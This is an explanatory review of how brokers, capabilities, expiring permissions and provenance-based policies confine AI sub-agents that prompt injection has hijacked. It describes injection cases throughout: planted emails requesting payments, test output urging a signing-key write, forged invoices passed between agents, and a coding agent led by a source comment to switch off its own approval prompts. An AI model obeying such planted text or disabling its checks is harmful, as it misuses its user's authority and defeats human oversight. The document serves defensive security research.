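# Confining what AI sub-agents can do when prompt injection manipulates them

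## Sub-agents, prompt injection and the idea of confinement

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, search the web, send messages or move money. In many systems, an orchestrator splits the user's task into parts and hands them to sub-agents, which are also agents. Because they are built on language models, all of these agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text that a stranger has planted in a web page or an email can steer a model much as its user's request does. Confinement means assuming that this will sometimes happen and designing the software around the model so that a sub-agent under a stranger's control can do very little.

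### How an agent acts and delegates

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names an operation, such as send_email or transfer_funds, and gives the details. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, reads the call, runs it against the mail server or the bank, and appends the result to the text the model will read before its next step. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that the sequence of calls isn't fixed in advance. The model generates each call from the text accumulated so far, and some of that text comes from outside. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, therefore treat a tool call from a coding agent as an untrusted request. The harness can refuse a request because the model has no direct access to files or accounts.

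An orchestrator can also delegate through a tool call. In the system that Bouras and colleagues built, the call that starts a sub-agent includes its role, subtask and permissions. The sub-agent then runs its own loop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain in five layers: the user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the tools. Legitimate authority starts with the user and should shrink as it passes down the chain.

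A user might give an assistant access to both a mailbox and a bank account, then ask it to go through the new mail and report what needs attention. The orchestrator starts a sub-agent to read the mail. This sub-agent needs to open messages but doesn't need to make payments. Whether it can make them anyway depends on how the harness handles permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes it as common practice to give the first agent one broad credential and pass it unchanged to every sub-agent and tool. (Both authors work at VotalAI, a company that sells access control for agents.) Under that practice, the mail reader can make payments even though nobody decided that it should.

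### Instructions that arrive as data

Now suppose one of the messages comes from a stranger and contains, among ordinary sentences, a request for the assistant to transfer money. If the sub-agent follows the request, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection. The stranger didn't need access to the assistant and only had to write something it would later read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that the recruiter's screening system will approve it.

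That title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem that engineers have solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending commands and values to the database separately, so that it never runs a value as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, including both the user's request and the stranger's email. Developers can mark the email as data, or train the model to give instructions priority over anything inside data, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish between the two. David C therefore expects that nobody may ever fix prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

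Even if models could tell the two apart, prompt injection would still be difficult to handle because agents often should act on outside content. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, so the right response depends on whether the department head really approved the refund. An agent that disregarded every such statement would not be fooled by a false claim of approval, but it would also fail to do its job when the claim was true.

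### The confused deputy

The stranger in the email case has no rights over the bank account, but the sub-agent does, and the attack uses the sub-agent's rights. This is called a confused deputy problem, after *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the company lost its billing information.

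Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in its own directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could check for the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to add each new one to the check. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one it was relying on for a given file. A sub-agent that reads strangers' mail with its user's full rights is in much the same position. David C considers the sub-agent's case worse, because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable".

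The compiler had what is now called ambient authority, permission that applies to anything a program names. Bouras and colleagues also find this authority in coding agents, where naming a file or a command is often enough to act on it.

The alternative is the capability, which grants permission for one kind of action on a stated range of resources. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system. Each computation ran with a list of capabilities, and each entry pointed to one object and stated what the computation could do with it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to an object. Hardy's compiler would have held one capability for the statistics file and received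 another from the user for the debugging output. The user had no capability for the billing file, so could not have passed one to the compiler.

Designers of agent systems have borrowed the idea somewhat loosely. In the system of Bouras and colleagues, the model still names files in ordinary text, and the harness looks up each name in a table of what that agent may do. An agent with two permissions for different purposes can therefore still be tricked into using one for the other's purpose, although the table stops it from using a permission it doesn't have.

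Nearly all later work on confining agents draws on two principles from the same 1975 paper, in the part headed *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Least privilege means that every program should run with the smallest set of permissions its job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, which also requires a foolproof way to identify where each request came from. In the email case, the check has to establish that the mail reader, and not some other agent, proposed the transfer. The check does little good if the mail reader can also reach the bank through an unchecked web browser. For agents, a broker outside the model does this checking by comparing each proposed action with the permissions of the agent proposing it.

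### What a hijacked sub-agent can reach

Dantuluri and Sundi propose to judge a system on the assumption that the attacker writes everything the model outputs. On that assumption there is no point in asking how the model would respond to a given email. What remains is the reachable action set, all the actions that a sub-agent could carry out if an attacker fully controlled its output. For a sub-agent s and the collection A of all actions that the tools offer, it can be written as

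R(s) = {a in A : the harness would carry out a if s proposed it}.

This definition includes neither the model's training nor its prompt. Jarmak (2026) similarly argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the possible damage depends on what an agent can actually do, and that a warning in the prompt does not reduce it. If the mail reader has its user's full rights, R contains every payment the user could make. If the harness lets it open only this week's messages, R contains only the opening of those messages. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a sub-agent that analyses a document can read the document but cannot write to the mailbox, even if an attacker has taken it over completely.

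The size of the set is a poor measure of danger, since a single large payment can matter more than ten thousand file reads. The set also lists actions one at a time, while some harms need a combination. In Muruaga's example, an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. The set can also understate what a permitted action does. Bouras and colleagues note that a coding agent allowed to run a project's tests thereby runs whatever code the project contains.

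A larger gap lies between what a sub-agent can do itself and what it can cause other agents to do. The mail reader sends its report to the orchestrator, which reads it like any other input. Suppose the report states that an invoice is due and gives the attacker's account number. On the orchestrator's instructions, a payment sub-agent may then pay it, acting within its own permissions, even though the transfer was outside the mail reader's reachable action set.

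*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses "cross-agent injection" for cases where a compromised agent plants instructions in messages that other agents read. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two diagrams, one showing who passed authority to whom and another showing where each piece of text came from and where it can go. A broker that checks only the first cannot trace the forged invoice's route. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which ties permissions to a purpose, also cites earlier evidence that access control alone may not be enough.

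### Making hijacking rarer, or making it matter less

The expected harm from prompt injection is roughly the chance that an attacker takes over an agent multiplied by the damage that follows. Defenders can lower the chance with filters, training and the marking of untrusted text, and can limit the damage with brokers and narrow permissions.

Lowering the chance that an injection manipulates a sub-agent has several advantages. Nobody has to specify in advance what each sub-agent may do, and the protection extends to actions that a permission check can't block because the agent must be free to take them. Success rates can also be low. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which three of the common attack strategies each worked in about 3.4% of attempts. When most attempts fail, defenders can also notice the failures. David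 C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries.

But a low success rate offers less protection when attackers can try repeatedly. The most used of those three strategies was tried about 111,000 times, so its 3.4% success rate amounts to nearly 3,800 successes. If each attempt on one user's assistant had that chance independently of the others, an attacker who sent twenty emails would have about an even chance of at least one success. The rate also covers only the attacks that people happened to try. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker, which rewrote its emails after each refusal, succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios against an assistant that had almost always resisted the unrevised emails.

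Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better models may never bring the rate down to zero without unacceptable trade-offs. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether a flow of information is proper depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what authority it is shared. They extend this theory from sharing information to taking actions. An attacker can supply a false value for any of these factors, such as a forged note of approval, or can argue persuasively, without falsifying anything, that acting would serve the user.

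Two situations can look identical to an agent deciding whether to make a payment mentioned in an email. In one, the user has approved the payment. In the other, an attacker has invented the approval, and nothing the agent can verify contradicts it. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability p. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These probabilities sum to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. For example, an agent that pays in only one such case out of ten will refuse nine out of ten honest requests that look the same.

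Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that this result is conditional. It does not show that every deployment contains such a pair of situations. A trusted check, such as cryptographic proof of who sent the message or a question to the user, can distinguish the two. They also make the broader claim that each check covers only some of the contexts an attacker could construct, and that unresolvable cases will become more common as agents work with less supervision. The theorem does not establish this broader claim, and I find it plausible only as a forecast.

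The broader claim is a plausible forecast, and the theorem does not establish it.

 

The same arithmetic applies to a broker. A rule that the mail reader may never pay anyone sets p to zero, so both the attack and the honest request always fail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise this objection to system-level isolation in general, which can stop an agent from acting on a genuine approval. With a broker, though, the mail reader can still report the request, and the user, or a component with access to the records needed to judge it, can then decide whether to pay.

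Limiting an agent's authority limits the damage because, as Muruaga observes, an injection is a risk only if the agent has the authority to do what the attacker wants. Dantuluri and Sundi take Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's conclusion as a premise and ask whether the permission layer holds once the model has been compromised. In their view, filtering cannot settle that question, because a filter is probabilistic and sits inside the boundary they assume the attacker has already crossed. David C recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot make payments from the user's account, so a sub-agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to either. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter rule in *Design Patterns for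 Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action, and the agent's output should not be able to manipulate other agents later.

Confinement has drawbacks. A person or program must work out which permissions each sub-agent needs before it starts, and the task fails if those permissions are too narrow. The guarantee also holds only if every component of the trusted computing base works correctly, including the broker, the store of permissions and whatever identifies the agent behind each request. Even then, a sub-agent that pays invoices must have permission to pay. A broker can cap the amount or restrict the payees, but within those limits it allows payment of a forged invoice just as it does a real one, so the user depends on the model's judgement or on a person who checks.

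## Formal arguments: what a broker guarantees by its rules

A broker can limit what a hijacked sub-agent does only if nothing the sub-agent writes can change its permissions. Designers can prove this without predicting what a language model will do, because the rules for creating, passing on and using permissions are ordinary software. CapScope, the system Bouras and colleagues built for coding agents, has three such rules.

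### CapScope's three rules

In CapScope, a capability is a pair, written Cap[e, φ]. The effect type e is Read, Write or Exec (running a shell command). The scope predicate φ is a test that takes the details of a tool call and returns true or false. For files, it checks whether the path lies inside a given folder. For commands, it checks whether the command begins with a listed entry such as pytest, which runs a Python project's tests. A capability covers a tool call if the call has effect type e and its details pass φ.

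One capability is no broader than another if both have the same effect type and every call that passes the first test also passes the second:

Cap[e, φ'] ≼ Cap[e, φ] exactly when, for every a, φ'(a) implies φ(a).

Permission to write the file src/parser.py is no broader than permission to write anything in the folder src. The reverse is false.

Each agent has its own store of capabilities, which the harness keeps outside the text that the model reads. (In some other designs, agents carry their permissions in signed tokens.)

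**Mint** creates permissions. Before any agent opens a file or runs a command, the harness makes a separate call to a language model with the user's request and the names, but not the contents, of the project's files. The model predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code then validates the prediction, turns it into a set of capabilities and freezes that set as the task's ceiling, D. The same step fills the orchestrator's own store, which can be smaller than D because an orchestrator that only coordinates may need only read permission. After that, new authority can come only from the user, who may approve an extra capability when the harness refuses a call. Bouras and colleagues treat each such approval as another Mint, and they switched these approvals off in their experiments.

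**Derive** passes permissions on. An agent that starts a sub-agent sends a list of the permissions it wants the sub-agent to have. The harness adds some that the role normally requires, then keeps only the entries that are no broader than something the delegating agent may pass on. For the orchestrator, that means the ceiling. For a sub-agent that delegates further, it means the sub-agent's own store. If C' is the completed list and D_i is what agent i may pass on, the new store is

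Σ_sub = {c' in C' : c' ≼ c for some c in D_i}.

**Invoke** runs an action. The harness allows a tool call only if the calling agent's store holds a capability that covers it. Otherwise, the harness blocks the call and sends the model a refusal. The check does not depend on why the agent proposed the call, so it works even when the injection goes undetected.

### Why manipulation cannot raise the ceiling

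Bouras and colleagues reach their conclusion by inspecting the rules, under which every action that runs traces back to a Mint. Written out in full, the argument uses induction on the length of the delegation chain to show that every capability in any agent's store is no broader than some capability in D.

The orchestrator's store comes from D, so the claim holds there. It also holds for any sub-agent that the orchestrator starts, because Derive compares each entry with D. Now suppose that it holds for an agent n steps down the chain, and that this agent starts another. Each capability c' in the new store is no broader than some c in the delegating agent's store, and that c is no broader than some d in D. A call that passes the test in c' therefore passes the test in c, and so also passes the test in d. The claim then holds n + 1 steps down. Since Invoke runs a call only when a capability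 in the agent's store covers it, the reachable action set of every sub-agent s satisfies

R(s) ⊆ {a : some d in D covers a}.

An attacker can influence the list passed to Derive and the calls passed to Invoke. The argument holds for any list and any calls, so it holds even if the attacker writes all of the model's output, as Dantuluri and Sundi assume.

Other systems rely on the same reasoning. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves that when skills call other skills and each child's capabilities are a subset of its parent's, the last skill in a chain can hold no capability that the first one lacked. *DelegateGuard* extends the comparison to grants with several parts. A child grant must stay within its parent's purpose, data labels, operations and permitted destinations. Its delegation depth, a whole number, must also be smaller than its parent's,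 so no chain can continue indefinitely.

The bound in CapScope is the ceiling D, though, so an orchestrator can pass on permissions it cannot use itself. A read-only orchestrator has to be able to start a sub-agent that writes, or no agent could repair the code. If an injection takes over the orchestrator, its own calls remain read-only, but it can request a sub-agent with any permission in D. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that injected text can shape the subtask an orchestrator writes, and therefore the permissions the harness selects. The ceiling holds against any manipulation, but how well permissions are divided below it depends on the orchestrator's requests.

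### The runner and the patcher

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the rules with a developer who asks for a fix to a login module's failing tests. Mint produces three capabilities: to read anything in the project, to write anything in the source folder src, and to run either pytest or a type checker. The orchestrator starts one sub-agent, the runner, to run the tests, and later another, the patcher, to edit the code. For the runner, it requests permission to read the tests folder and to run pytest. Neither permission is broader than an entry in the ceiling, so Derive grants both. The runner's store contains no Write capability.

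An attacker has planted code in the project that makes the tests print an official-looking message with instructions to put a new signing key in one of the source files. Anyone who knew that key could forge login tokens. The runner runs the tests and reads the message. If it complies, it proposes a write to a file in src. The harness finds no Write capability in the runner's store and refuses, so the file stays unchanged even though the injection manipulated the model.

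A list of forbidden actions would not have stopped this write, because the target is an ordinary source file and the request involves no suspicious command. A stricter policy written for this one task but shared by all its agents would not have stopped it either. Let N_i be the set of actions that agent i needs. If all the agents share one permitted set G, the task can succeed only if G contains every N_i. The runner can then do anything the patcher needs to do, including write to src. Removing that write from G would block both the attack and the repair. With separate stores, each store need only contain its own agent's N_i. In the 300 live runs that Bouras and colleagues carried out, far fewer injected actions took effect under separate stores than under a shared policy.

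Separate stores help only when the agent that reads the injection doesn't need the permission the attacker wants. If the patcher had read the same request in a source comment, its own Write capability would have allowed the edit. The refused runner can still report the proposed edit to the orchestrator as if it were a finding.

### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because it assumes most of what the guarantee requires. It does not cover actions that reach the world without passing through Invoke. *Kairos* (2026) points out that when a broker guards a declared list of tools, complete mediation is an assumption about the deployment, not a property of the broker. Kairos therefore places its check at the edge of the isolated environment where the agent runs, so every effect must pass through it.

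*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) reports a machine-checked proof that no directive in its AI workflow system can bypass the capability check. Such a proof covers only the system as modelled, so it no longer applies if someone later connects an extra tool by another route. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, lists complete mediation among seven deployment assumptions behind a machine-checked theorem about brokers. If mediation is incomplete, a manipulated sub-agent can reach everything the unchecked route gives access to, however narrow the permissions in the store.

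Mistakes in the scope predicates are harder to notice, because every call still goes through the check. If a predicate accepts more than its author intended, the induction remains valid, but the ceiling is higher than the author thinks. Such mistakes are easy to make with file paths and shell commands. A path can start in a permitted folder and then lead outside it through `..` or a link, so CapScope resolves the real location before comparing it with the permitted folder. It also splits a compound command into its parts and checks each one, because otherwise permission to run pytest could also allow any command that followed it on the same line.

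CapScope's Read permissions govern the dedicated file-reading tool, but the command tool accepts programs that search and list files, and these can look outside the permitted folders. Bouras and colleagues say plainly that CapScope does not protect confidentiality.

The first grant matters most because every grant below it inherits its errors. CapScope protects the first grant by having Mint finish before any agent reads the project's contents. Mint does read file names, though, and an attacker might have chosen them. Bouras and colleagues left that possibility out of their evaluation. Dongol's theorem similarly requires that attackers cannot write to any source the system treats as trusted, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders cannot be a trusted source.

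*DelegateGuard* measures how errors in the initial grant affect security and useful work. It replayed 45 simulated attacks against the same broker, varying only the initial grant. With a minimal grant, none succeeded. When one external web address was added to the permitted destinations, as someone might do for convenience, 30 succeeded, even though the broker worked correctly in all 45 cases. It stopped only the attacks that relied on revoked permissions. Grants that were too narrow blocked useful work, and leaving out the permission to transmit made all 45 legitimate counterparts of the attacks fail.

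The trusted computing base must also be out of the agent's reach. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) cites a 2025 vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which a comment in a source file led the agent to switch off its own approval prompts and then run a command. If any action in R(s) can change the rules that define R(s), the set no longer limits anything. A broker's settings, permission store and code must therefore lie outside every scope it grants. In CapScope, the model can neither read nor modify the stores, and each sub-agent runs as a separate process.

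Even with all these conditions met, the runner's permission to run pytest also lets the attacker's planted code run. The runner has no Write capability, so it cannot change the file through the harness. The test process could still change the file directly unless it runs in a sandbox, which restricts what a running program can access.

### Permissions that expire

None of CapScope's three rules revokes a permission. A broker might revoke one when an agent starts reading text from strangers, or when the work that needed it is done.

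Dongol's theorem on withdrawal on reading applies to agents that fix a plan from the user's request before they read anything untrusted. Dongol compares such an agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same broker but has a model that never obeys planted instructions. The real agent counts as secure if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. By the theorem, every plan is secure in this sense if the broker permanently withdraws, at the first untrusted read, all the tools an injection could call. Dongol checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

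What an injection can leak depends on when the agent loses its sending tool. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's email and then a secret. If its plan withdraws the tool after the agent reads the secret, an injection in the email can make the agent send the secret out before the withdrawal. If the plan withdraws the tool between the email and the secret, an injection can still make the agent send private data it already held. Only withdrawing the tool before the agent reads the email prevents both leaks, but then the agent can no longer reply to the email.

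User approval could restore that ability, but Dongol shows the approval has to be specific. If a user approves one use of the sending tool, an injected message can use up the approval before the intended reply goes out. Approving the exact reply avoids this, because an injected message with different contents fails.

Dongol's conclusion is stronger than CapScope's because it covers what an attacker can learn as well as which actions are permitted, but its theorem assumes a weaker attacker. Each injection triggers only one call, the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem does not yet cover systems with several agents, including those where a hijacked sub-agent reports to an orchestrator.

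In the follow-up paper, Dongol extends the theorem from leaks to unwanted actions, again by comparison with the reference agent. Suppose a user asks for payment of an invoice, and text in the invoice tells the agent to change the payee. The comparison accepts the resulting payment, because an invoice that named the attacker as payee would have had the same effect on the reference agent. It rejects an instruction to make a second payment, because no invoice could cause the reference agent to make one under that plan. Preventing the payee change requires fixing the plan, which trusts the invoice.

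*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) deals with permissions that outlast the work they were for. Portico, a broker for coding agents, enforces a written contract for each task. The contract sets what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, what it may never do and which events end a temporary permission. When the agent's request matches the contract, Portico issues a handle, which the agent needs in order to act. The handle is a reference that works for one resource, one kind of effect and one period. Once the period ends, Portico removes the handle from the options the model sees and refuses any attempt to reuse it.

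In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, the task is to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it through to a second. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test. It requests the second file, receives handles for reading and writing it, and makes the edit. When the tests pass, Portico withdraws those handles, and a later attempt to use them fails. The agent can't access a file of packaging notes at any point, because the contract forbids it.

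Only trusted software or an authenticated person can end or renew a permission. Passing tests are valid grounds for doing so if Portico itself started them, but the model's claims that it has finished or needs the file again are not.

The guarantee is also proved by induction, this time over the sequence of calls. At the start, every permission in force satisfies the contract. Before each new call, Portico processes any events that end a permission, deletes the associated handles and recalculates the remaining permissions. Only a request that matches the contract can add a permission, so no later call can rely on an expired handle. If calls run in parallel, Portico must check the handle again immediately before the action, because the permission could end after the first check.

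To isolate the effect of expiry, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs within scope. When the agent then tried to reuse an expired permission, Portico refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases, a live model read contaminated text containing instructions to reuse an old handle to write a file, alter the version history or contact a network address. None of these actions took effect under Portico, and all six did without expiry. These results follow from the rules, because the comparison version has no rule that would let it refuse. They show that the software follows its design, but they can't be used to estimate how often attackers would succeed in practice.

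It is harder to predict from the rules how much work will still get done. Across 37 coding tasks with five runs each, Portico completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permitted tools and paths. A version that allowed no later requests succeeded in 21% of runs. In separate tests on real software projects, Portico succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while a version whose permissions did not expire succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that ended permissions too early or offered no way to renew them, and to models that did not request them again. Mistakes in the contract also carry over into Portico's decisions. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately listed an irrelevant file as available on request, Portico allowed the forbidden access.

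When an agent's permissions end, any permissions it passed to sub-agents must end too. Otherwise, a sub-agent still waiting in a queue when the user cancels the task may later start work with permissions that nobody withdrew. In *DelegateGuard*, revoking one capability revokes every capability derived from it. The broker blocked all five simulated attempts to act after a cancellation, whereas a fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all five.

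### Rules that depend on what happened before

Neither a narrow scope nor an expiry date can separate proper from improper use of a permission when the two requests look the same to the broker. *DelegateGuard* proves this briefly. Suppose a broker ignores the content and volume of what an agent sends, and permits the agent to post to a destination that outsiders can read. The broker then makes the same decision about a harmless message and a message with the same labels that contains a secret, so if it permits the first, it also permits the second. In DelegateGuard's tests, all the remaining leaks went through public code-review comments, which the agents had permission to write.

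A broker can distinguish more cases if it takes account of earlier events. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes FORGE, which checks each action against a policy written in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database queries. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with a link wherever one event may have influenced a later one. When an agent proposes an action, FORGE gathers facts about the action, the user's verified identity and everything in the graph that leads to the action. It then derives every conclusion that follows from these facts and the policy's rules. If any rule denies the action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If a rule allows the action and none denies it, the action runs. If no rule does either, a default applies. Datalog evaluation always terminates with a single result,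 so the broker always reaches a verdict.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system in which five agents search US drug labels for evidence that a type of drug affects a health outcome. Under the policy, an agent could query the drug-label database only if a supervisor had approved that instance of the agent and the user had the right role. A fixed list of permissions cannot express a condition about prior approval. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and the system still reached the correct answer in all 15 runs with FORGE. A blocked agent received an explanation, obtained approval and tried again, which raised the average running time from 59 to 67 seconds. The policy ensures that a supervisor has approved the agent before it queries the database, but not that the supervisor was right to approve it.

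The same graph supports rules about data flow, such as a ban on external emails that depend on both an untrusted document and a secret file. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants injections in the results of an agent's tools, and combined it with a simple prompt defence that repeats the user's request. Adding a FORGE policy that traced where each action and its details came from reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% with the prompt defence alone to 0.9%. Without any attack, the agent completed 62.5% of its tasks under this policy, compared with 83.7% under the prompt defence alone. A stricter policy, which refused consequential actions once untrusted text had entered the context, reduced attack success to 0.6% but left only 33.2% of tasks completed.

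Those rates follow AgentDojo's scoring, which counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the forbidden call, even if FORGE blocks it. When Palumbo and colleagues left out attacks whose calls FORGE had blocked entirely, the rate under the tracing policy fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successful attacks were in the agent's final written answer to the user, which FORGE did not check in that deployment.

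FORGE's guarantee has the same form as CapScope's: if the policy implies that an action should not run, it does not run. It too requires complete mediation, and agent code escapes the check if it opens its own network connection below the level FORGE monitors. But FORGE also needs an accurate record of events. If a link is missing, FORGE applies the policy to an incomplete history. Palumbo and colleagues describe surplus links as the safe kind of error because they lead to more blocking. This is true of rules that deny actions, but if a rule allows an action because an approval preceded it, a surplus link could connect the action to an unrelated approval.

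Someone also has to write the policy. Palumbo and colleagues used a language model to translate written instructions into Datalog, and they note that the translation is not guaranteed to be correct because it can drop a condition or add one that nobody asked for. FORGE will enforce a mistranslated rule as reliably as a correct one.

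## Simulated delegation: counting the actions a hijacked sub-agent can reach

A broker's rules limit what a hijacked sub-agent can do, and a simulation can count the actions they still allow. Dantuluri and Sundi did this in August 2026 for a broker they had built. When every agent shared one credential, a compromised sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 actions in their synthetic environment. Under the broker, it could carry out 1.5 on average. That average comes from the size of the simulated tasks, though, and was calculated without an attacker.

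### How the broker issues and checks permissions

Each agent has a workload identity, a cryptographic credential that the infrastructure gives a running program so that other software can verify which program it is. Permissions start with a person, who logs in through an ordinary identity service. The broker turns that person's grant into a signed token that lists what the first agent may do.

An agent delegates by presenting its token to the broker and requesting a separate one for the sub-agent. The broker confirms that the first token belongs to the agent presenting it, then issues a second token with permissions narrowed to the subtask. The second token expires soon and works only with that sub-agent's identity.

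Every tool call also goes to the broker, which checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked the token, whether the caller has the right identity, and whether the token's limits allow the action. The broker decides without using a language model. It then records the chain of delegation in a tamper-evident log. Revoking a token also revokes the tokens derived from it.

A sub-agent whose token only lets it open messages can't make a payment, even after an injection has taken it over. An attacker who gets the token can't use it from another machine, because that machine lacks the sub-agent's identity.

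### Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

Dantuluri and Sundi signed their tokens in the style of macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed for cloud services in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the key or derive the key from it.

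The service that issues a macaroon keeps a secret root key K. It signs the identifier with K, then uses each signature as the key for signing the next caveat:

σ₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The holder receives the identifier, the caveats and only the last signature, σₙ. To add a caveat, the holder uses σₙ as the key for the next step and passes on the result. The holder can't remove the last caveat, because that would require the previous signature, σₙ₋₁, which the holder never received and cannot work out from σₙ. When the macaroon comes back with a request, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the final signature and checks that every caveat holds.

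In one of Birgisson and colleagues' examples, a storage service issues a macaroon for all its blocks of data. A first caveat limits it to blocks 100 to 500, and a second limits it to reading. A holder who then added a caveat allowing blocks 1 to 1,000 would gain nothing, because the first caveat must still hold.

Macaroons let a holder narrow a permission without contacting the service that issued it. Dantuluri and Sundi instead have the broker issue a new token at every delegation, so that it can tie the token to the new holder's identity and track what to revoke. Their rule that permissions only shrink therefore depends on both the signature and the broker comparing each request with the parent token.

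In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) simulated a system that lacks that comparison. Its chain for health insurance claims runs from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. The system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. In the remaining test, they added permission to approve reimbursements to the permissions the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's. The check accepted the change because it verified who was in the chain and in what order, but didn't compare the permissions at successive steps. They tested this check in isolation. In a complete request, an outsider without the signing key could not have made the change.

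The other weak point is the key. HMAC uses the same secret for signing and checking, so anyone who can verify a record could also forge one, as *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, points out. *AIP* also notes that researchers at Google DeepMind have nevertheless based a proposed delegation token for agents on macaroons, which it considers suitable where one organisation trusts all its verifiers. In the insurance chain, Donno and colleagues gave the hospital's agent the shared key. The agent raised the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000 and signed the altered record, which passed every check. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker prevents this by not sharing its secret, but an organisation that ran many such brokers would have to protect the secret in each one.

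### How the count works

Dantuluri and Sundi define an action as one tool applied to one resource. For example, a small office with three tools (read, write and delete) and four resources (an inbox, a calendar, a folder of invoices and a payroll file) has 3 × 4 = 12 possible actions. An orchestrator starts one sub-agent to read the inbox and the calendar, and another to read the invoices.

To count what each could do if hijacked, a test program can submit all 12 actions with the sub-agent's token and record how many the broker allows:

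|R(s)| = the number of pairs (tool, resource) that the broker allows s to use.

The broker allows two actions for the first sub-agent and one for the second, a mean of 1.5. With a shared credential and no broker, each sub-agent could carry out all 12 actions. If the office adds four more resources, each sub-agent could carry out all 24 actions with a shared credential, while the mean under the broker stays at 1.5.

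Dantuluri and Sundi's published experiment has the same structure on a larger scale, with 2,000 random delegations among 8,100 actions. With a shared credential, the compromised sub-agent reached all 8,100 actions every time. Under the broker, it reached a mean of 1.5 actions, which they describe as exactly the delegated subtask. If the delegations had averaged 40 actions, the mean would have been about 40, and the broker would have worked equally well.

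They place more weight on the fact that reach under the broker doesn't grow with the environment, and they decline to state the reduction as a single percentage. In the office example, the broker cuts reach by 87.5% with 12 actions and by almost 94% with 24, although the broker and the tasks are the same.

The experiment still tests whether the program implements the rules correctly, because the proof that delegated permissions can only shrink covers only the rules themselves. A broker that compared the tool but not the resource would have let the second sub-agent in the office also read the inbox, the calendar and the payroll file, raising the count from one to four. Dantuluri and Sundi found no such error across 2,000 delegations.

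However, the scenarios don't sample attacks. The experiment assumes that the attacker already controls the sub-agent, so nobody wrote an injection and no language model read one. Running more scenarios would therefore provide no more information about attackers. Donno and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work, where they repeated five attacks 100 times each. They say the repetitions show how the software behaves on those inputs but don't estimate how often it would catch an arbitrary attack.

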